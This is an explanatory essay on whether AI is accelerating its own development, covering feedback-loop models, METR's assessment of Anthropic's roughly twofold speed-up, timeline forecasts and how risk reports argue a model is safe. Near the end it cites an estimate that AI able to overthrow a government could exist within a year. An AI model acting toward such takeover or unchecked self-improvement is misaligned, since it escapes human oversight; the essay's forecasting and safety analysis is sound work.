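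The published estimates of software progress that they cite range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training on a small scale, to tenfold, for everything a company does to improve its models. The ratio a/b is 0.4 with 1.5-fold growth, 1.0 with threefold growth (another estimate for the first stage), and 2.1 with tenfold growth. Whitfill and colleagues used 0.95 in their earlier forecast. So nobody can yet say with confidence whether a is greater than b. The method also assumes steady growth, but growth has recently sped up. No lab has published how much computing power it uses to run AI researchers.

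### How strong the loop is now

Even if a is greater than b, research input may not rise in step with software. A model can get much better at answering questions without being much more useful in a lab. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

L = (a/b) × (effect of capability on research input) × (effect of software on capability)

L now stands for the strength of the whole loop rather than labour. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If L is above 1, AI progress speeds up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

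They chose this term because people use "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note of the same title, observe that some writers mean any feedback from models to better models, while others mean feedback that needs no humans. The difference matters for the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. In these models it might not, because if L were below 1, progress would keep slowing even if AI did all the research.

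To estimate L, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups engineers report, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, or 60% of that threshold, though they think it has been rising. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and it depends on self-reports, which are a poor measure of productivity.

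Ramez Naam's estimate is much lower. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an L between 0.1 and 0.2.

A loop that can't sustain itself may still matter a great deal. Suppose that new chips and staff produce one unit of progress. That progress makes AI researchers more productive, which adds another L units, and these add L² more. The total is

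1 + L + L² + … = 1 / (1 − L)

With L at 0.6, long-run progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. With Naam's figures, it is only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. A lasting doubling of the pace requires L = 0.5, well below the level at which the loop sustains itself. But a loop of that strength would slow down if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing.

Friction may also keep L low. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that adding more agents and compute to a problem will produce increasing repetition and waste. It draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. This is an argument for a low a and a high b, but it doesn't provide a value for either.

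### Growth spurts

L can also change. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, and they show how this could produce a burst of growth that later runs out.

Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55% of the original, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process cost nothing, training would be only twice as efficient. Some processes can also be improved only so far. If the low-level code that runs on a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double the speed.

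AI will probably first improve the parts of research where a computer can check the result, such as making a finished model run faster. A new architecture takes much longer to evaluate. So a company's progress could accelerate rapidly for a year or two while AI worked through the checkable improvements, then return to roughly its old pace.

The loop could also speed up only one kind of capability. AI research needs models that are good at improving algorithms, and companies could make rapid progress on that skill without comparable gains in others, such as running a business. This narrow acceleration would still lead to automated research if research consisted mainly of checkable problems. If research depends on judgement that such problems don't require, the loop would be limited by a shortage of human labour, the only input that software can't increase.

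Whitfill and Cunningham are least certain about how better models speed up algorithmic progress. They find no overwhelming argument that the acceleration will end early, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and conducted some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

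thezvi reproduces METR's list of what its staff could see. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training over time, computing power by type of training, headcount, spending on AI agents, surveys of employees, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out.

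METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

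Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

### Is the acceleration real?

METR's main public evidence is that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's models gained about as much in twelve months as they would have in two years at the old pace.

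Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models the public has never used. In spring 2026 the case rested largely on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. At the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, that put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was within the margin of error of the earlier trend, so a sceptic could reasonably have called Mythos a one-off jump.

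Anthropic then trained three more models between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR dated unreleased models to when most employees could use them. Including the recent models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9, and made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

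The 95% interval for this estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or how to model the difficulty of tasks. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scores that were too low would weaken the finding, while a difference in tuning would mostly affect comparisons between companies.

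METR's overall judgement, based partly on the redacted evidence, is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Most but not all of the team shared this view, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. Before the assessment, METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because diminishing returns meant it should require a large increase in some other input. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because the assessors changed their minds in response to the data.

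Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

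### What caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for Anthropic's progress. Other uses of compute could still have contributed, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to the compute that researchers had for experiments.

METR's subjective guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff had no common view on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

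The effects of AI and hiring are harder to separate than a single percentage would show. In the equation, hiring another researcher brings a larger gain if AI makes each researcher more productive, so part of the benefit comes from combining the two. A company might also hire more people because AI has made them more valuable.

Humans still lead AI research. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers, though they saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. The speed-up so far is therefore weak evidence about a fully automated loop, in which AI would also have to choose the research questions and human labour would no longer be a bottleneck.

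METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and found no clear evidence of any. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Twelve months is also a short horizon. In the example with a = 0.6 and b = 0.75, the loop slows from the start, but the second doubling takes only 11% longer than the first, which would be easy to miss.

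### How much more productive are the researchers?

To double the company's pace, researchers must become more than twice as productive, because they still share the same chips. If progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute doesn't change, reaching 1.9 times the original pace requires labour to be 3.2 times as productive. If AI accounts for only 80% of the increase in pace, the required productivity multiple falls to 2.7.

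Anthropic's staff report far more than that. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By the same formula, a twelvefold gain would have made the company progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's interval. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence.

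People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and a follow-up showed signs of a real speed-up. METR thinks the newer estimate is probably too low, because developers increasingly held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the study missed many of the heaviest users (METR, 2026). The first trial still shows that self-reported speed-ups can be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

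In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey of this kind for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test, under which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI tools and having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes an effect that large as very unlikely. Someone who finishes one kind of task in a quarter of the time may honestly report a fourfold gain that falls far short of this standard.

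### Eight times as much code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. In a simple model that illustrates the reasoning, research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else a researcher does, so both matter equally. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This is close to the 2.7 that METR's estimate would require.

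The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and the gain in research is 2.0. If code is weighted at a quarter instead of a half, the gain from eight times as much code is 1.7. Kwa assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and notes others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

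If code and the rest of the work can't replace each other at all, someone who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their useful output once coding took no time. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that much of it was of little use. A commenter on Kwa's note describes a similar case, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Deciding between these accounts would require knowing how much of the new code contributed to results.

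Evidence from outside the companies avoids this problem because it is a direct count of results. METR's *Notes*, where its staff post unpolished research, include two attempts to use such evidence. One sorts contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun by whether people or agents made them. The other, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for a faster rate of discovery in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

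The speedrun has a fixed target and a public record of every improvement, so outsiders can see both the gains and the diminishing returns. In METR's own tests, the newest agents found real improvements, which is evidence that AI can do useful research, though on a small model and at a modest scale. Records of discoveries cover more fields, but the count can rise because more people are using agents on old problems, even if the agents haven't improved. A burst of discoveries may also exhaust the problems that are easiest for AI.

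None of this evidence comes close to supporting a twelvefold company-wide gain. A twofold to threefold gain in individual researchers' productivity fits the code figures and METR's assessment, but both come from Anthropic's data. If that gain is real, Naam's estimate looks too low for Anthropic, because a loop with L at 0.1 or 0.2 would eventually raise the pace by at most a quarter. Naam could still be right if most of the present gain is a one-off.

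### A faster pace or an accelerating one

AI tools could double the pace of progress once without starting a feedback loop. Suppose that a company's coding agents triple its effective research input and then stop improving. Progress speeds up, but this also uses up easy ideas faster, so the rate of progress gradually falls back to what the increase in staff and chips can support. The company stays ahead of where it would have been without the agents, but the gap doesn't keep growing.

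The table starts from twice the old pace and assumes that b is 0.5 and that software efficiency was tripling every year before the speed-up. In the first two rows, chips and staff keep growing as before. The last row repeats the accelerating example, in which all research input rises in step with software and a is 0.6.

| Cause of the doubling | Pace now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
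| One-off gain from AI tools | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Loop at half the strength needed to sustain itself | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loop that sustains itself | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

A measurement as imprecise as METR's, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, couldn't distinguish the second row from the third after one year, but probably could after two. If the third row is right, though, Anthropic's software would by then be several hundred times as efficient as it is today, so a clear result from the index could come too late to be useful.

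Other data would let us answer this question sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first two would narrow the range for a/b. A company could also measure software progress separately from computing power by training models on the same number of chips with its methods from successive quarters and comparing the results.

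The other unknown is how much each new model adds to research. The loop stays below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated if an extra point on the capabilities index keeps raising productivity by about 9%, and crosses it if that figure climbs past 15%. Self-reports can't establish the figure, but a company could run an experiment. For a few weeks at a time, it could randomly assign some research teams to the newest model and others to the previous one, give them the same budget for experiments, and have people who don't know which team used which model judge the results. Repeating this with each generation would show whether the gain from a better model is growing or shrinking. The drawback is that some teams would work more slowly for a few weeks.

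## Who bears the burden of proof?

The published evidence doesn't settle whether the trend will continue as far as automated research, and people on each side often say the burden of proof lies with the other. They may mean that whoever makes a claim must give reasons for it, that everyone should believe a default view until they hear reasons not to, or that whoever wants to do something must first show it is safe.

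The logician Richard Whately separated the first two meanings in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). A court presumes a defendant innocent, so the prosecution has to make its case. This doesn't mean that most defendants are innocent, or that this one probably is. Likewise, a debater who holds the less likely view can still be entitled to wait for the other side's argument.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Dialectics* (1977), distinguished the burden of supporting a claim, which stays with whoever opens with it, from the burden of answering evidence, which moves to the other side once the first has produced reasonable evidence. "AI will automate its own research by 2028" and "AI will level off before it can do research" are both opening claims, so whoever makes either one has to support it.

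Someone who spreads their probability over the next 40 years commits to less than either side does, but still commits to specific probabilities. An even spread from 2027 to 2066 gives automated AI research a 7.5% chance of arriving in the first three years. METR's time horizon has grown about tenfold in a year, so a critic could fairly ask why that chance is so low.

### What Alexander asks of the sceptics

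Alexander puts the burden on anyone who claims that AI capabilities will never reach some particular scary level. In the Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, he says that if they have a model of AI progress, they should explain what it is, whether it includes the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and where earlier modellers went wrong. If they have no model, he says they should explain why they don't start from Lindy's law.

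Alexander's challenge is fair to someone who says "never" and whose only argument is that exponentials end. Several sceptics have met it. Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown in computing power and calculated the resulting delay, and Ge and colleagues published a curve that later models could refute. But the challenge doesn't apply to the many sceptics who doubt a particular date rather than saying "never".

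People who expect automated research by 2028 also need either a model or a default. Lindy's law is an incomplete default for them because it estimates how long a trend will last, not what the trend will lead to.

The word "scary" also makes the challenge sound stronger than it is. Danger is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't affect who bears the burden of proof. Someone who predicts that solar panels will stop getting cheaper has to give the same kind of explanation, even though cheap solar panels aren't scary.

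### What counts as carrying on as before

In a 2026 online exchange about short AI forecasts, one participant used Moore's law to argue that the burden of proof falls mostly on whoever predicts that a trend will break. The participant said that predicting in 1995 that the law would continue was a confident forecast in a sense, but predicting its end needed more justification. The participant then conceded that it wasn't entirely clear where the burden should lie. The other participant replied that the end of Moore's law could be roughly predicted from physics, since nobody can build a transistor smaller than an atom.

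That limit was distant in 1995, and a known limit changes the default only for forecasts that come near it. The smallest features on a 1995 chip were about 350 nanometres wide, roughly 1,500 times the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. Doubling the number of components halves the area available to each one, so shrinking alone could allow about 21 more doublings, or some 42 years at one every two years. Someone in 1995 could therefore have known that the trend would end by the late 2030s and still have had no reason to expect it to end by 2005.

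A further problem for AI is that "things carry on as before" describes two incompatible futures. METR's trend has lasted seven years, so Gott's formula gives it a 70% chance of lasting another three. But people have led AI research since the field's founding workshop in 1956, and the same formula gives that 70-year-old state of affairs only a 4% chance of ending in the next three years.

If three more years of the trend would be enough to automate research, the two defaults contradict each other. Neither default is neutral, because the 4% figure ignores everything that has happened in AI since 1956 and the 70% figure leaves out whether longer time horizons lead to automated research at all. A sceptic can claim to be defending the status quo, meaning the present division of labour, and so can an extrapolator, meaning the present rate of growth. They can settle this only with evidence about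 AI, which the appeal to a default was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Is an unexplained trend evidence?

One critic of short forecasts goes further, arguing that extending a trend without explaining what will cause it to continue is closer to mysticism than to science. The critic's main example is Anthropic's revenue, which grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. Three more years at that rate would bring it to $9 trillion, and six would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy. The critic also points out that investors can't beat the market just by buying the shares that have risen most over the past three years.

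Both examples involve a known obstacle. A company can't earn many times what the world produces, and share prices already reflect what buyers expect, so a rise that everyone could foresee would have happened already. Neither obstacle has an obvious counterpart in AI capability, at least over the next few doublings.

A trend can be evidence even if nobody can explain why the curve rises. The 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview were much more likely if the exponential was continuing than if it was levelling off at three to five hours, so the result is evidence for the exponential.

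The critic is right that such evidence has limits. Spain's economy grew every year from 1994 to 2008, and Gott's formula would have given that trend a 93% chance of lasting another year, but the economy shrank in 2009. An economist who knew how much of the growth came from a property boom would have been more worried than someone who knew only the growth figures.

Forecasts based on causal accounts of AI progress haven't always been more accurate than extrapolating the trend. For example, AI capabilities improved faster in 2024 even though growth in chip sales had slowed. Extrapolating the trend without explaining it is probably enough to forecast the two doublings that would take the time horizon from a working week to a working month. But a forecaster who predicts a horizon a hundred times longer has to say where the computing power and the ideas will come from.

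The critic also offered a bet, which people on either side could do more often. The critic loses if Anthropic's annualised revenue reaches $200 billion by June 2027, a figure it would exceed if it kept growing at the old rate.

### How big an update a short forecast needs

The second participant in the Moore's law exchange raised a more careful objection than the demand for a cause. Ten or twenty years ago, sensible people were very uncertain about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, so anyone who now confidently forecasts that it will arrive soon must have changed their mind a great deal and should be able to list what changed it.

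The participant gave the example of someone who once put 80% on AGI being more than 15 years away and, five years later, puts 50% on its arriving within ten. Both estimates concern the same date. At first, the person put 20% before that date and 80% after it. To make the two sides equal only by ruling out possibilities, the person has to remove at least 60 points from the later side, or three quarters of its probability, leaving 20 on each side. If five of the early points lay in the five years that have passed without AGI, only 15 remain, and the person has to remove 65 from the later side.

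This sounds enormous, but Bayes' rule describes the same change in a less dramatic way:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if AGI is near / probability of the evidence if AGI is far)

The odds went from 20:80 to 50:50, so the evidence had to be four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far. Allowing for the five years that passed raises that ratio to a little over five.

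The objector's own estimate of the chance of AGI within five or ten years has risen by a roughly similar amount, from below 2% to about 5%. That rise requires evidence at least 2.6 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. The table shows how much the starting estimate matters.

| Probability before | After evidence with a ratio of 4 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 49 |
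| 5% | 17% | 19 |
| 20% | 50% | 4 |

Two people could agree about what the past few years have shown and still put the probability that trends will continue as far as automated AI research at 8% and 50%. Much of the apparent dispute over evidence may therefore be about what it was reasonable to believe in 2015, which neither can now prove. It would help if each published their 2015 estimate along with their current one.

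The request for a list is still reasonable, but a list makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Progress in mathematics, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index each seem to favour short timelines. If each were twice as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, and they were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be eight. But much of the progress in all three comes from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If they are really a single piece of evidence, the combined ratio is still two.

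The first participant answered that AI agents can already do almost all the mental work people do, measured by the time people spend on it, or are a few doublings of METR's time horizon away from doing so. The objector replied that models had turned out to be able to do a wide range of technical tasks without much general intelligence, and still need vastly more examples than a person to learn something new. The objector therefore asked why success on METR's tasks would show that anyone has the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery. The first participant instead took the same results as a sign that tasks in general need less general intelligence than people thought.

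This disagreement is about the likelihood ratio. If models can do well on these tests while lacking something that research requires, the results are about as likely when AGI is far away as when it is near, and they should hardly change anyone's estimate of when it will arrive.

Sceptics of this kind often deny less than their opponents think. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi sets out to argue only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, and someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then can agree.

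### From the curve to automated research

A forecast of automated research contains two claims, that the measure will keep rising and that a high enough value brings automated research with it. Arguments about Lindy's law concern only the first. Ignoring the possibility that automation comes by some other route,

P(automated research by a date) = P(the measure reaches a level by then) × P(that level is enough)

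If we count the trend from 2019, Gott's formula gives a 73% chance that the recent pace lasts long enough to reach a horizon of 100 working months. Someone who thinks such a horizon has a 60% chance of being enough for automated research would then forecast a 44% chance that the trend reaches automated research. Counting from mid-2024 instead lowers that forecast to 29%. The 60% is an invented figure that can't be estimated from METR's chart.

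Critics of the benchmarks mostly attack this second factor, some with data. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI widened between June and October. Unlike the slogan about exponentials, this argument gives a reason that anyone relying on the chart has to answer, even if its method is rough.

Forecasters who build detailed models know about the problem. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method's weaknesses huge. They say it is unclear which finite time horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as models improve. In August they came to prefer coding uplift, a measure of how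 much AI speeds up AI companies' own software engineers.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR had similar doubts. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and he found that changing the one for faster-than-exponential growth could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight parameters and doesn't use METR's time horizon.

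The first equation describes the growth of software efficiency S:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ measure the benefits of more labour and more computing power, and β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

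The second equation connects capability to automation:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, σ is the logistic function, and v sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. Most arguments about trends leave out this step from a rising measure to automated research.

Kwa based the values on other models and on asking around. He assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year. In his model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. To be cautious, he also assumed that automation never quite reaches 100%, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the others.

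The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. He says a later date could also result from a high β combined with automation that follows capability slowly. Both are needed, because he gets 2034 even with β at 0.9.

The time it takes to go from 50% automation to 99% depends heavily on v. Effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), and Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. If effective compute kept growing at its initial rate of 13-fold a year, this would take less than three years at the low end and seven and a half at the high end. Nobody has measured v well. Kwa suggests measuring it by running repeated trials of how much AI speeds people up, or simply by listing what a company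 automates each year.

The model depends less on AI speeding up its own development than one might expect. With α in the middle of his range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only two to three times as productive. Growing computing power accounts for much of the remaining progress. Someone who doubts that software can improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips could therefore still accept a date in the early 2030s.

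The model also leaves out research taste as a separate skill. A sceptic who thinks that, say, a tenth of research work will stay unautomated for decades can put that into the equations, which caps the labour multiplier at ten. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He spent about 15 hours building the model and writing it up, and he puts little weight on the exact date. But he has stated his assumptions clearly enough that a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

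### What moved the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its current model, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI along the way (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the dates only slightly.

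In November they moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50%. The group also sees a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

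The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
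| Extend the growing productivity gain per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from Anthropic, some of it self-reported. For the last row, Lifland and colleagues ran their old model many times and discarded the runs that didn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date.

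Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. This is a reason to distrust the model, but also some reason to distrust the measurement. To raise a 4% chance to an even one, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it weren't. A ratio that high seems hard to justify for a figure as uncertain as METR's. A ratio of four would raise the 4% only to 14%.

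This calculation is too harsh if the old model was badly wrong, and its makers now list several ways it might have been. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues more bluntly that people surprised by METR's report had made a mistake well before they read it, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Either way, Lifland and colleagues have met their burden in the first sense. They gave a dated probability, named the evidence that changed it and published how unlikely they had thought that evidence was.

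Greenblatt has explained his own updates in a similar way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts hours or days. These restrictions make the claim much more modest than it looks from the headline number, and much easier to test.

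### Erdil's 20%

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is sceptical of such early dates, and his median for full automation is 2040. He debated Kokotajlo in November. Their main disagreement, as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises it, is over the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, though in the conversation itself Erdil says 10 to 20% over the next three years.

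Erdil's reason is that Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data for long enough to improve software by many orders of magnitude. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to give this high credence, but he doesn't claim that it is impossible or that the capability curves are about to flatten.

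By the arithmetic above, moving from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of four. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the gap between them was not huge, but it will take some time to show who was closer. Suppose, for illustration, that Kokotajlo gives automated research a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and Erdil gives it 7%. If it arrives, the result favours Kokotajlo by about eight to one. If it doesn't, the result favours Erdil by only about two to one, because Kokotajlo had given that outcome a 45% chance. One year without automated research should therefore weaken the early forecasts but not rule them out.

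### Showing that a model is safe

Unlike a forecaster, a company that releases a powerful model has to decide before the evidence is complete, and others share the harm if it is wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR published a review of that argument in May.

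METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but Anthropic had not met its burden of proof. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

The problem was mostly with a staff survey. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests that Anthropic used to measure autonomy, so the company asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who believed it was zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

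Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them afterwards and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never gave a direct answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that questioning only the people with worrying answers tends to bias the result in one direction.

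The argument also had a gap that no survey could have closed. Anthropic reasoned that if a model can't fully automate research, the risk from automated research is low. METR marked its agreement with this step as "uncertain" and replied that AI could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction, which might still speed up progress enormously.

METR based its conclusion on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model and the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can collect such evidence only after releasing a model, so it can't help anyone decide beforehand whether the next one is safe.

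Another question is who judges whether a company has met the burden. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but it neither did so nor removed anything. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of these reports, had not requested one when the August report came out.

### Why stakes change the duty and not the odds

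In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure we need to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. Rudner and Jeffrey can both be right about AI, because the seriousness of a mistake affects how much evidence we should require before acting, but not how likely a prediction is to be true.

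A simple rule makes this exact. Let p be the probability of a disaster, D the loss it would cause, e the share of that risk which a precaution removes, and K the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

p × e × D > K

Suppose the disaster would be 40 times as bad as the downside of the precaution, and the precaution halves the risk. The precaution is then worth taking whenever p is above 5%. Someone who puts p at 2% should not take it, but people who put p at 20% and 50% both should, and further argument about which of those two is right wouldn't change what they should do.

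Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Although he thinks this probably won't happen, he wants the labs to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

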